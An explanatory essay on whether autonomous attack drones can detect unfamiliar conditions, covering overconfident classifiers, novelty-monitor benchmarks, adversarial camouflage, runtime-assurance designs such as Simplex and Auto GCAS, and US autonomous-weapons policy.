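The method worked very well on noise and on house numbers, and it did not reduce accuracy. It made no useful difference on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things. A hay wagon on a bridge is closer to those photographs, so the experiment is less encouraging for a drone than the results on noise and house numbers suggest. The experiment is eight years old and used small pictures, and larger networks may do better.

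Recalibration corrects the network's percentages without changing the network itself. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing 8, 4 and 3 by 2 gives 4, 2 and 1.5, and the confidence in "truck" drops from 97.6 to 82 per cent. Engineers choose the divisor so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled pictures.

Those pictures normally come from the training conditions, so the correction is only accurate under those conditions. A divisor large enough to lower the Air Force program's confidence from 90 per cent to 25 at the new angle would have made its confidence much too low at the old one, where it performed well. Dividing also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the program would have given the same wrong answers with less confidence. The theorem about distant inputs still applies, because the gaps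 between scores still grow without limit after division.

People can catch what these corrections miss. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes American soldiers who noticed that a Maven algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed. They consulted the developers, who improved it for a wider range of weather. The unit worked with its software suppliers in 90-day cycles. Air Force Times reports that every Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. A jammed drone has neither safeguard because it is cut off from the people who would notice its errors or decide whether it should strike.

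### An enemy who looks for the gaps

Unlike the weather, an enemy tries to fool the system. Suppose a recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time in 19 out of 20 equally common conditions, and 10 per cent of the time in the twentieth. If chance decides the conditions, it will be right about 91 per cent of the time overall. If the enemy can find the twentieth condition and create it at will, the recogniser will be right only 10 per cent of the time. Broader training raises the average by reducing the number of bad conditions, but the enemy can exploit any one that remains.

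The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. According to Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, the engineers collected data for six days while US Marines walked around in front of the device. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

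Any human sentry would have been suspicious of a giggling box that moved. The detector had learned from data on people walking, and none of the Marines looked like that. Scharre told Task and Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do by 2023, and six days of pictures is a tiny training set. His point that people in war keep adapting has held up better than the result. The Marines had no technical knowledge of the network and only had to guess what it was trained to recognize, then do something else.

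Russia has tried the same thing with aircraft. Satellite pictures from August 2023 show bombers at the Engels air base with car tyres laid over their wings and bodies. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited tyres on wings as a classic way to stop computer vision models from recognizing a plane. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* takes her remarks as confirmation that the tyres are meant to confuse missile seekers. Those seekers probably include some that compare an infrared picture with a stored library, a simpler technique than a learned classifier. Nobody has published a hit rate with and without them, and an earlier War Zone article, *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, said it was unknown how well the tyres worked.

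Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at its bases. A convincing decoy can lead software to attack a false target with high confidence, whereas a disguise leads it to miss a real one. If an enemy could make an ambulance or a farm truck look like a military vehicle to the software, the attack could kill civilians instead of only wasting a drone.

Moore's main concern was speed. If it takes six months to retrain a model to recognize planes with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. The 90-day cycle that Probasco describes is twice as fast but still far too slow to keep up. Moore wanted soldiers near the front to label new pictures and retrain models themselves, which could cut the delay considerably. A drone already in the air and cut off by jamming would still have to finish its mission with the old model.

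Deception hampers the enemy too. A crew must clear the tyres off a bomber before it can fly, and soldiers cannot somersault across a battlefield for long. The enemy also has to learn which disguises work, which is difficult because an attack may fail for other reasons. But captured drones make this much easier, especially unencrypted ones like those at Zaporizhzhia. An army that recovers a working recogniser can test covers, paint and branches in front of its camera for as long as it likes, and then issue the best disguise to every truck driver.

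## Whether a machine can tell that it is outside its training conditions

A recogniser that labels a hay wagon as a truck does no harm if a novelty monitor detects that the picture is unusual and stops the attack. Researchers have tested such monitors for about ten years and found that they do well on inputs very unlike the training data but much worse on inputs that differ only slightly from it.

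### Four kinds of monitor

Most monitors calculate one number for each input and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold, but they differ in how they calculate it.

The oldest design for neural networks uses the recogniser's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a standard for later methods to beat. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their rule is:

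raise an alarm if the highest softmax confidence is below *t*

Engineers choose the threshold *t*. The rule can work even when a network is overconfident, as long as its confidence is usually a little lower on unfamiliar inputs. But it fails on the hay wagon, whose scores of −2, −6 and −7 give the same 97.6 per cent confidence as the real truck's scores of 8, 4 and 3.

An energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away, which is how high the scores are:

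energy = −log(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Low energy means that at least one class fits well. The truck has an energy of −8.02 and the wagon 1.98, so a threshold of zero separates them. This works only if the network gives the wagon low scores, which it might not do if it relied on the road or the wheels.

A third design measures distance in feature space. Just before its last layer, a network has reduced the picture to a list of numbers called features. The monitor stores the average features μ of each class, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. For a new picture with features f, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

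distance = the smallest value, over all classes, of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

If the features vary independently, the squared distance is calculated by dividing each feature's difference from the average by that feature's usual spread, squaring the results and adding them up. Suppose trucks average 10 on one feature, with a spread of 1, and 50 on another, with a spread of 20. A picture with features 14 and 50 has a squared distance of 16. A picture with features 10 and 70 has a squared distance of only 1, because trucks often differ that much on the second feature.

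Engineers can also train several networks on the same data, from different random starting points, and measure how far they disagree:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and one bit when it is split evenly between two classes. If two networks both give a picture a 50 per cent chance of being a truck and a 50 per cent chance of being a tank, their disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0, because their predictions are the same even though the picture is ambiguous. If one network gives a 100 per cent chance of a truck and the other a 100 per cent chance of a tank, the disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1. Running several networks takes several times the computing power, which matters on a small drone.

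### How researchers score a monitor

A monitor's detection rate is the share of novel inputs that set off the alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. A more sensitive threshold raises both rates.

Researchers use AUROC to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, and it equals the probability that the monitor scores a random novel input as more unusual than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 100 per cent.

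AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is. On the hardest set of pictures in the comparison below, the best AUROC was 84.2 per cent, but with the threshold set to allow 5 per cent false alarms, the best monitor still missed 65 per cent of the novel pictures.

### Large differences and small ones

The usual test takes a network trained on ImageNet-1k, about 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of thing, and shows it new photographs of those kinds mixed with photographs of other things. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tried 21 monitors on a strong recogniser called EVA02-L and reported the best result for each set of novel pictures.

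| Novel pictures | Difference from the training data | Missed at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | Large | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| Assorted objects (OpenImage-O) | Large | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | Large | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| Hand-checked photographs (NINCO) | Small | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| Close relatives of known kinds (SSB-hard) | Small | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Mislabelled photographs (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | Small | 65.0% | 84.2% |

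The earlier illustration of the engineering reply assumed a monitor that caught nine in ten unfamiliar scenes with 5 per cent false alarms. In this table, the monitors reach that level on the sets of plants and assorted objects, but on none of the sets that differ only slightly from the training data. An unfamiliar model of military truck probably differs only slightly too, since it shares its wheels, outline and road setting with trucks in the training data.

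The figures also somewhat overstate how well the monitors would work for an army, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best monitor for each set after seeing the results, while an army has to pick one before it encounters anything new. But some of the older sets contain pictures of known kinds, so a few of the apparent misses are not errors.

The mislabelled photographs are an unusually harsh test. They come from ImageNet's own validation set and show things outside its 1,000 categories that people had wrongly given one of its labels. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray. Annotators confirmed 655 such pictures. Human checkers had already missed these errors, so the test doesn't show that a person would do better than the monitor.

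No detection method does best in every test. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports average results for an older network, ResNet-50, on the three test sets that differ greatly from the training data. Energy had an AUROC of 89.5 per cent, confidence 85.2 and Mahalanobis distance 74.3. But in the newer tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, variants of Mahalanobis distance missed the fewest mislabelled photographs on six of eight recognisers.

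An obvious remedy is to collect examples of novelty and tune the monitor on them. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested how much of the benefit carries over to new examples. They first tuned monitors on half of a set of novel pictures and tested them on the other half, which is close to common practice. They then tuned monitors on several sets and tested them on a set not used in tuning.

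| Average AUROC | No tuning | Tuned, same source of novelty | Tuned, new source of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (11 networks) | 89.1% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (6 network designs) | 80.8% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The figures are for a simple monitor that uses all the network's features. On ImageNet, about a quarter of the gain from tuning remained when the source changed. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the tuned monitor was worse than the untuned one at detecting a new source. The monitor had mostly learned to recognize particular collections. An army that tunes its monitor on covers captured last month could likewise get excellent test results but poor protection against next month's covers.

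*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that recognisers achieve near-perfect results on a standard collection of radar images of military targets, but that engineers usually set the threshold for classing a target as unknown with a few test samples. As more new types of target appear, the threshold becomes less accurate and eventually stops filtering them out.

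### How often an alarm is right

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if novel scenes are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of novel scenes and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of familiar ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 scenes.

| | 1 scene in 1,000 is novel | 30% of scenes are novel |
|---|---|---|
| Novel scenes | 100 | 30,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 28,500 |
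| False alarms | 9,990 | 7,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 80.3% |
| Novel scenes missed | 5 | 1,500 |

When unfamiliar scenes are rare, drones that stop at every alarm will stop in about a tenth of all scenes, nearly always unnecessarily. If a mission contains 20 familiar scenes and the false alarms are independent, only 12 per cent of missions will finish without one (0.9²⁰). In practice false alarms probably cluster, for example in one smoky valley, so more missions would finish without one. Soldiers would still be tempted to switch the monitor off.

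When 30 per cent of scenes are novel, four in five alarms are correct, and soldiers have good reason to trust them. But the drones now stop in more than a third of all scenes, so few would finish a long mission. They also continue through 1,500 novel scenes without raising an alarm.

Novelty tends to be rare in an exercise on a well-photographed test range, but it may be common in the opening weeks of a war against a new enemy. A unit that sets its threshold during exercises would therefore set it for the wrong conditions. The enemy also has some control over how common novelty is.

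A 95 per cent detection rate is optimistic for scenes that differ only slightly from the training conditions. If the monitor performed as the best one did on the mislabelled photographs, with 35 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, it would miss 19,500 of the 30,000 novel scenes.

### What a monitor can learn in principle

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined when enough training data would let a machine detect unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm they consider sees only familiar examples during training. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, whichever novel inputs from a stated range later appear.

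Detection is provably not learnable when the range of possible novel inputs is unrestricted, because familiar and novel inputs may then overlap. If a familiar and a novel source can both produce the same picture, the best response depends on how often each does so. The training data contains no information about the novel source, so adding more of it cannot determine that response.

Ruling out overlap is not always enough to make detection learnable. For a monitor built from a standard fully connected network, it is enough only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of pictures, but even a small camera can produce vastly more than anyone could collect. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

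Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful result by adding the assumption that every novel input is more than some known distance from every possible familiar one. The monitor can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It will never miss a novel input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region.

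A monitor that judges whether an input is familiar by its distance from known examples may need a very large number of them. If the familiar values of one feature span a range 100 times the safe distance, about 100 well-spaced examples are enough. With ten such features, if familiar inputs can fall anywhere in their combined range, the monitor needs roughly 100¹⁰ examples, or a hundred billion billion. Real pictures occupy a small part of that range, so practical monitors need far fewer.

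Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that monitors do better in practice than the impossibility theorems imply because real data have convenient properties and the theorems cover the worst case, while benchmarks measure something closer to the average. This is a reasonable answer to the theorems when the novelty comes from weather or terrain, but a weaker one when an enemy is looking for the worst case.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

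Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to the usual monitors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that confidence and energy scores measure how unsure a network is about which known label to choose, while distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. An input can be novel even when the network is sure of the label and the features are not unusual.

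In one experiment, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart did so with 95 per cent accuracy. When a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance was used to detect pictures of dogs, which the network had not been trained on, its AUROC was 53.7 per cent, barely better than a coin flip. The network had not needed any feature that separates cats from dogs to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so the monitor could barely distinguish the two animals. A network trained to tell tanks from army trucks may likewise never learn what distinguishes an army truck from a farmer's truck.

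A monitor can also mistake familiar inputs for novel ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which gives a network low confidence in any one label even though the photographs resemble its training data. Confidence-based monitors could barely distinguish these photographs from novel ones, with an AUROC of about 60 per cent.

The common remedies have flaws. Disagreement among networks shrinks as they get more training data, even though novel inputs still exist. Training a network to be unsure about sample outliers helped it detect many kinds of novelty, but cut its accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered pictures of things it knew. Detection improves slowly as models get larger. For one very large model, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on both familiar and novel examples, an advantage no real monitor would have. The classifier's AUROC was still more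 than 5 points short of perfect.

Li and colleagues show convincingly that these scores measure something other than novelty. But high scores often coincide with novelty, since the monitors caught 98.8 per cent of the unfamiliar plants. The argument is a reason to distrust any guarantee that a monitor will detect unfamiliar conditions, but a weaker reason to operate without one.

A commander cares more about whether the drone will misjudge a scene than whether the scene is novel. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch, and that very good scores on novelty detection can give a false impression of safety.

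Suppose a drone meets 1,000 scenes, of which 100 are novel. It misjudges 40 of the novel scenes and 27 of the familiar ones. A perfect novelty monitor, with an AUROC of 100 per cent, would stop the drone in all 100 novel scenes. It would prevent 40 of the 67 errors, miss the other 27, and interrupt the drone in 60 scenes it would have judged correctly.

Defenders of run-time monitoring can accept much of this because they do not rely on novelty detection alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, calls it "only one part" of monitoring, which also includes checks on the sensors, the context, the model's outputs and whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) adds direct checks on the vehicle, such as whether an aircraft has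 left a permitted area. Such a check works however strange the scene is because it does not depend on recognizing anything.

Collins Aerospace also questions whether engineers using its approach can make the monitor and the backup simpler to verify than the learned component they guard. Engineers can do this for a monitor that checks a boundary on a map, but they may not be able to for one that has to judge whether a blurred shape is an unfamiliar truck, because that monitor is itself a learned model with its own training conditions.

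### A familiar truck on the captured bridge

At the bridge, a monitor has a fair chance of detecting heavy smoke or falling snow, which change the whole image. An unfamiliar cover on a truck changes much less of the image, and the benchmark results suggest that a monitor would often miss the cover.

When friendly troops have taken the bridge and are driving captured trucks across it in clear weather, all four designs give normal readings. Confidence is 97.6 per cent, energy is −8.02, the features are close to the average for trucks, and the networks' outputs agree. A more sensitive threshold would not help, because the monitor would also raise an alarm at every enemy truck. This is the overlap in the first impossibility theorem, where two different situations produce the same picture.

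*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that DARPA's programme on open-world novelty sorts changes into a hierarchy of objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. In this hierarchy, a strange cover is a new object. The capture of the bridge is an event that changes the relation between the trucks and the troops on the near bank, and it can happen without any object in the picture looking different.

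A monitor that has sound recordings of many earlier attacks on bridges might flag this one as unusually quiet. But an army may not have attacked enough bridges to know what is normal.

### Describing the scene in words

Some researchers use language models to detect scenes whose parts are all familiar but which are odd as a whole. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi et al., 2023) starts with a case in which a self-driving car followed a truck carrying traffic lights. The car's software detected a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. It had correctly recognised the objects as traffic lights, but they were switched off and being transported.

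Their monitor repeatedly converts what the robot observes into a written description and gives it to a language model, which looks for anything that could make the robot misbehave. They reconstructed the traffic-light case in CARLA, a driving simulator, to demonstrate that a language model can do this kind of reasoning. Reconstructing a known failure is good evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how often the method would detect failures nobody has thought of.

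Large language models are slow for a moving vehicle, so the system in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) splits the work into two stages. Before the mission, it converts descriptions of normal experience into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, and stores them. During the mission, the first stage converts each new scene into an embedding and compares it with the stored ones to calculate an anomaly score. The second, slower stage then reasons about what the anomaly means, and the planner allows for the delay.

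This method also measures distance in feature space, but it compares the meanings of descriptions instead of visual features. It suits the truck full of traffic lights because the description contains the clue. On the captured bridge, a description such as "three army trucks crossing a bridge" would closely match the stored missions, so the fast stage might not raise an alarm and the slower model would have nothing to examine. A camera-based description is also unlikely to mention that nobody is shooting.

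Larger tests exist for a simpler use of language, which is to detect unfamiliar objects. A vision-language model can score how well a picture matches a word. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared each picture with the names of the 1,000 known kinds and with a list of names for other things:

familiarity = match with known names ÷ (match with known names + match with other names)

They tested eight models on the mislabelled photographs, again allowing 5 per cent false alarms.

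| List of other names | Average share of novel pictures missed |
|---|---|
| None (best score from the known names alone) | 77.8% |
| General dictionary | 74.6% |
| About 20 close relatives of each known kind, written by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the novel objects | 13.8% |

With the correct names, the best model missed only 6 per cent. The models could therefore tell most of these objects apart, but only when somebody had supplied the right word. A language model can write 19,600 candidate names with little effort, which is an improvement on asking engineers to imagine them, but the monitors still missed more than half of the pictures. Detection also remains worse for small differences than for large ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that its method, another of this type, has an AUROC of 96.7 per cent on textures and 84.2 per cent on the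 hand-checked NINCO photographs.

### What DARPA's programmes measured

DARPA (2019) launched its SAIL-ON programme because AI systems adapted poorly to the changing conditions that troops face, such as an adversary's surprise actions or unfamiliar terrain. One of its tests used the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how the evaluators kept the people who built the software players apart from those who invented the changes to the game. The software had to react during play, without going offline to retrain.

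One change to Monopoly alters only the colour of Boardwalk, the most expensive property, so that it no longer shares a colour with neighbouring Park Place. Boardwalk's owner can now build houses on it without first buying Park Place. A player that understood the game would take advantage of this.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* that their software did best on most measures in an independent evaluation. Each trial was 100 games against three standard opponents, with one hidden change introduced partway through. A detection counted only if the software had raised no false alarm beforehand. Before the change, the software won 76 per cent of its games.

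| Type of change | Detected (easy, medium, hard) | Games won afterwards (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| New values, such as different rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| New kinds of object or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Properties moved or regrouped | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The software was best at detecting new values, which is unsurprising, because its designers had given it a list of values to track and the game supplied many of them directly. It missed more than half of the new kinds of object and action. Higher detection rates also did not always bring better results. With hard regroupings, the software detected only a third of the changes but won more games than before, while with hard new objects it detected almost half but lost most of its games. This supports the argument of Guérin and colleagues that detecting novelty and avoiding mistakes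 are different achievements.

Another Monopoly program did better overall, detecting 73.8 per cent of hidden changes with no false alarms, according to *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021). Both programs had a large advantage over a drone because they received the state of the board as exact symbols and did not have to interpret a picture.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scoring system that SAIL-ON researchers also designed for a simulated military strike. Software earns 1 point if it destroys the target without friendly casualties. It earns half a point if it correctly detects a novelty but understands it only well enough to abort. It earns nothing if there are friendly casualties or it runs out of time.

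Under these scores, attacking earns *p* points on average, where *p* is the probability that the software completes the strike properly, and a justified abort earns 0.5. Software built to maximize its score would therefore attack whenever *p* was above 50 per cent. A commander who wanted 95 per cent certainty before attacking near friendly troops would have to award 0.95 for aborting, and the software would then abort far more often.

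DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tested monitors on real vehicles. In its first phase, described in DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), a small aircraft taxied on an airfield under learned control. The monitoring software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its pictures, the software detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.

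DARPA presented these as successful demonstrations but published no detection or false alarm rates with them. Its programme manager said the technology still needed important work before deployment, including better coverage of hazards and environmental changes. The airfield was also a forgiving place to test a monitor, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

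## Whether a safe fallback exists in combat

Unlike the taxiing aircraft, a drone in flight can't just stop when something goes wrong, and abandoning an attack midway also has consequences. Engineers can reliably protect an aircraft from its own complex software when a computer can measure the danger and a simple manoeuvre avoids it. This is true when the danger is hitting the ground, but much less true when it is attacking the wrong truck.

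### A simple controller behind a complex one

Much of runtime assurance follows a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha of the University of Illinois set out in a 2001 paper. A capable controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine most of the time. When it is about to do something dangerous, a switch gives control to a simpler controller, which performs less well but which engineers have checked thoroughly. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes the result as combining the safety of the simple controller with the features of the capable one.

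Sha has illustrated the principle with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program might contain bugs. A checker tests whether its output is in order and contains all the original items. If the output fails the test or arrives late, a slower program that has been mathematically proven correct sorts the original list instead. The final list is right however bad the fast program is. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

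An army might instead try to make its drones safer by giving them several different programs, in the hope that the programs won't all fail together. Sha was cautious about this. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarizes the 2001 paper as arguing that splitting a development budget among several versions can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple, reliable core that protects the critical functions matters most.

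In a moving vehicle, the checker has to look ahead. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for a Simplex switch, which in words is:

use the complex controller's command if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise use the backup's command

The safe set has to be the recoverable set, which contains only the states from which the backup can still prevent the accident. A drone in a steep dive five metres above the ground is outside this set, even though it hasn't crashed yet, because no controller can save it.

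### The last moment to pull up

Suppose a drone is diving straight down at 50 metres per second and must not go below a certain floor. The backup takes 0.2 seconds to act, and then slows the descent by 30 metres per second every second. The drone needs this much height above the floor:

height = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × pull-up acceleration)

= 50 × 0.2 + 50² ÷ (2 × 30) = 10 + 41.7 = about 52 metres

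The switch can leave the complex controller alone while the drone is above 52 metres, however strangely it is flying, but must act before the drone drops below that height. At 100 metres per second, the threshold rises to 187 metres because the second term grows with the square of the speed.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of its numbers. If ice or damage cuts the pull-up to 20 metres per second squared, a drone that switches at 52 metres will go through the floor at about 29 metres per second. Engineers therefore add a margin for the worst aircraft condition they expect, but somebody has to decide what that condition is.

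Simplex does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a number that is positive while recovery is possible and zero at the edge of the recoverable set. For this drone, ignoring the delay, it is:

B = height above the floor − speed² ÷ 60

The filter lets any command through as long as it meets the barrier condition:

rate of change of B ≥ −k × B

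The constant *k* sets how quickly the drone may use up its margin, B. If *k* is 1 per second, a drone with a margin of 50 metres may lose it at no more than 50 metres per second, and one with a margin of 5 metres at no more than 5 metres per second. The permitted rate of loss shrinks with the margin, so B never falls below zero.

| Height above floor | Margin B | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
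| 142 m | 100 m | Nothing; the drone may even dive faster |
| 92 m | 50 m | No further increase in speed |
| 67 m | 25 m | Slow the descent by at least 15 m/s² |
| 42 m | 0 m | Full pull-up, 30 m/s² |

Smoother control has drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that barrier-function filters must solve an optimization problem while the vehicle moves, and that they can chatter, or flip rapidly between commands. Designs that blend the two controllers gradually are hard to verify. Reachability methods, which calculate every state a vehicle might reach, also need a lot of computing, and their estimates can grow with each step. The paper favours Simplex where computing power and time are short, as they would be on a small attack drone.

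### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which predicts an F-16 fighter's path over a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to pass the last point at which it could miss the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. In this case, the capable but unverified controller is the pilot, who may have fainted in a tight turn or lost track of which way is up.

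The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those accidents. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths.

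According to Air Combat Command, the Auto GCAS test programme that ended in 2010 recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. Air Force Reserve Command reports that the system has since saved a pilot from a training squadron in Tucson. The unit that tested it had lost one of its pilots in 2001, when he and a photographer died in an F-16 that hit the ground and didn't have Auto GCAS.

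The saves happened in service, which makes them much stronger evidence than a demonstration. But the problem suits the method unusually well. Flying into the ground is always wrong, the ground stays where the map shows it, and the enemy can't easily change the terrain. The pull-up takes a few seconds, and the pilot can then carry on with the mission.

Learned controllers have flown under similar protection. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force made 21 test flights with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can hand its controls to experimental software. The learned controllers flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft's safety system could disconnect the software if it went outside set limits, and two people on board could take over. DARPA announced in 2024 that the people on board had not needed to take over during the dogfights. This is good evidence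 that engineers can let a learned controller fly hard manoeuvres within flight limits, but the X-62A did not have to decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy.

Runtime assurance also has an industry standard, F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017 as a guide to bounding the behaviour of aircraft with complex functions. The US Air Force's prototype uncrewed fighters, which first flew in 2025, separate outside suppliers' mission software from the aircraft makers' flight software. That separation gives engineers a natural place for a safety check, though it doesn't by itself show that a check will work in battle.

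### Whether "the target is still hostile" can be a safety condition

Breaking off an attack is physically easy. A drone diving at a truck at 50 metres per second, with the same delay and pull-up as before, can still turn away until about a second before impact. Breaking off is also a simple backup, because a drone that doesn't strike can't hit the wrong target. Almost all the difficulty lies in the switch, which has to trigger the backup at the right time.

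The switch can check altitude with a height measurement and some arithmetic, but to check hostility it would have to determine who owns the trucks, which the complex software may be getting wrong. That check is as hard as the task itself, whereas the check in Sha's sorting program was easier than sorting. A learned monitor that tried to do it would have the weaknesses that benchmark tests have found in novelty monitors.

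Even writing the condition down is hard. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The article presents this as a problem of legal definition and responsibility, but it would be just as much a problem for a programmer. A tank driving at 30 kilometres per hour for 20 minutes can end up anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. A lone tank under a tree might have come from the approved formation, another enemy unit or a friendly one.

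Programmers can specify limits to use in place of a judgment about hostility. At the bridge, these might include a boundary on the map, a maximum number of strikes and an expiry time for the order. The machine can enforce all three with a clock and a position sensor, without having to recognize anything. The expiry time is the most interesting because it limits how out of date the commander's knowledge can get.

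University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, gives the usual formula for the chance that a system works without failure for a time *t*. The same formula can describe the assumption that the enemy holds the bridge:

chance that the assumption still holds = e^(−rate of change × time)

If a bridge like this one changes hands on average once in ten hours, the chance that it has done so is about 3 per cent after 20 minutes and 18 per cent after two hours. A commander could pick the longest delay with a tolerable risk. In a real battle the rate isn't constant, because it rises when somebody attacks the bridge. If friendly troops plan to assault at noon, an order to strike vehicles on the bridge should expire before noon, however recently the commander gave it.

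An expiry time would have protected the friendly troops in the captured trucks if they took the bridge late enough, but not if they took it five minutes after the drones left. Runtime assurance can enforce a commander's preset limits more dependably than a drone's complex software can, but it can't give the drone the capacity for doubt that those limits were meant to replace.

### What American policy requires

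The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires tests and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within time, area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

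A jammed drone can't obtain operator input, so its only option under the clause is to terminate the engagement. But it would do that only if it, or something else on board, detected that it had gone outside its limits. At the captured bridge, the eight drones would arrive on time, stay inside the permitted area and attack vehicles that matched their orders, so none of those limits would stop them. The directive's glossary would still class the strike as an unintended engagement, because the commander never meant to hit friendly troops, but the rule provides no way to detect one.

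The directive lists jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and it calls for designers to minimize failures. It specifies that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, which leaves the trade-off to the people who approve and use the weapon.

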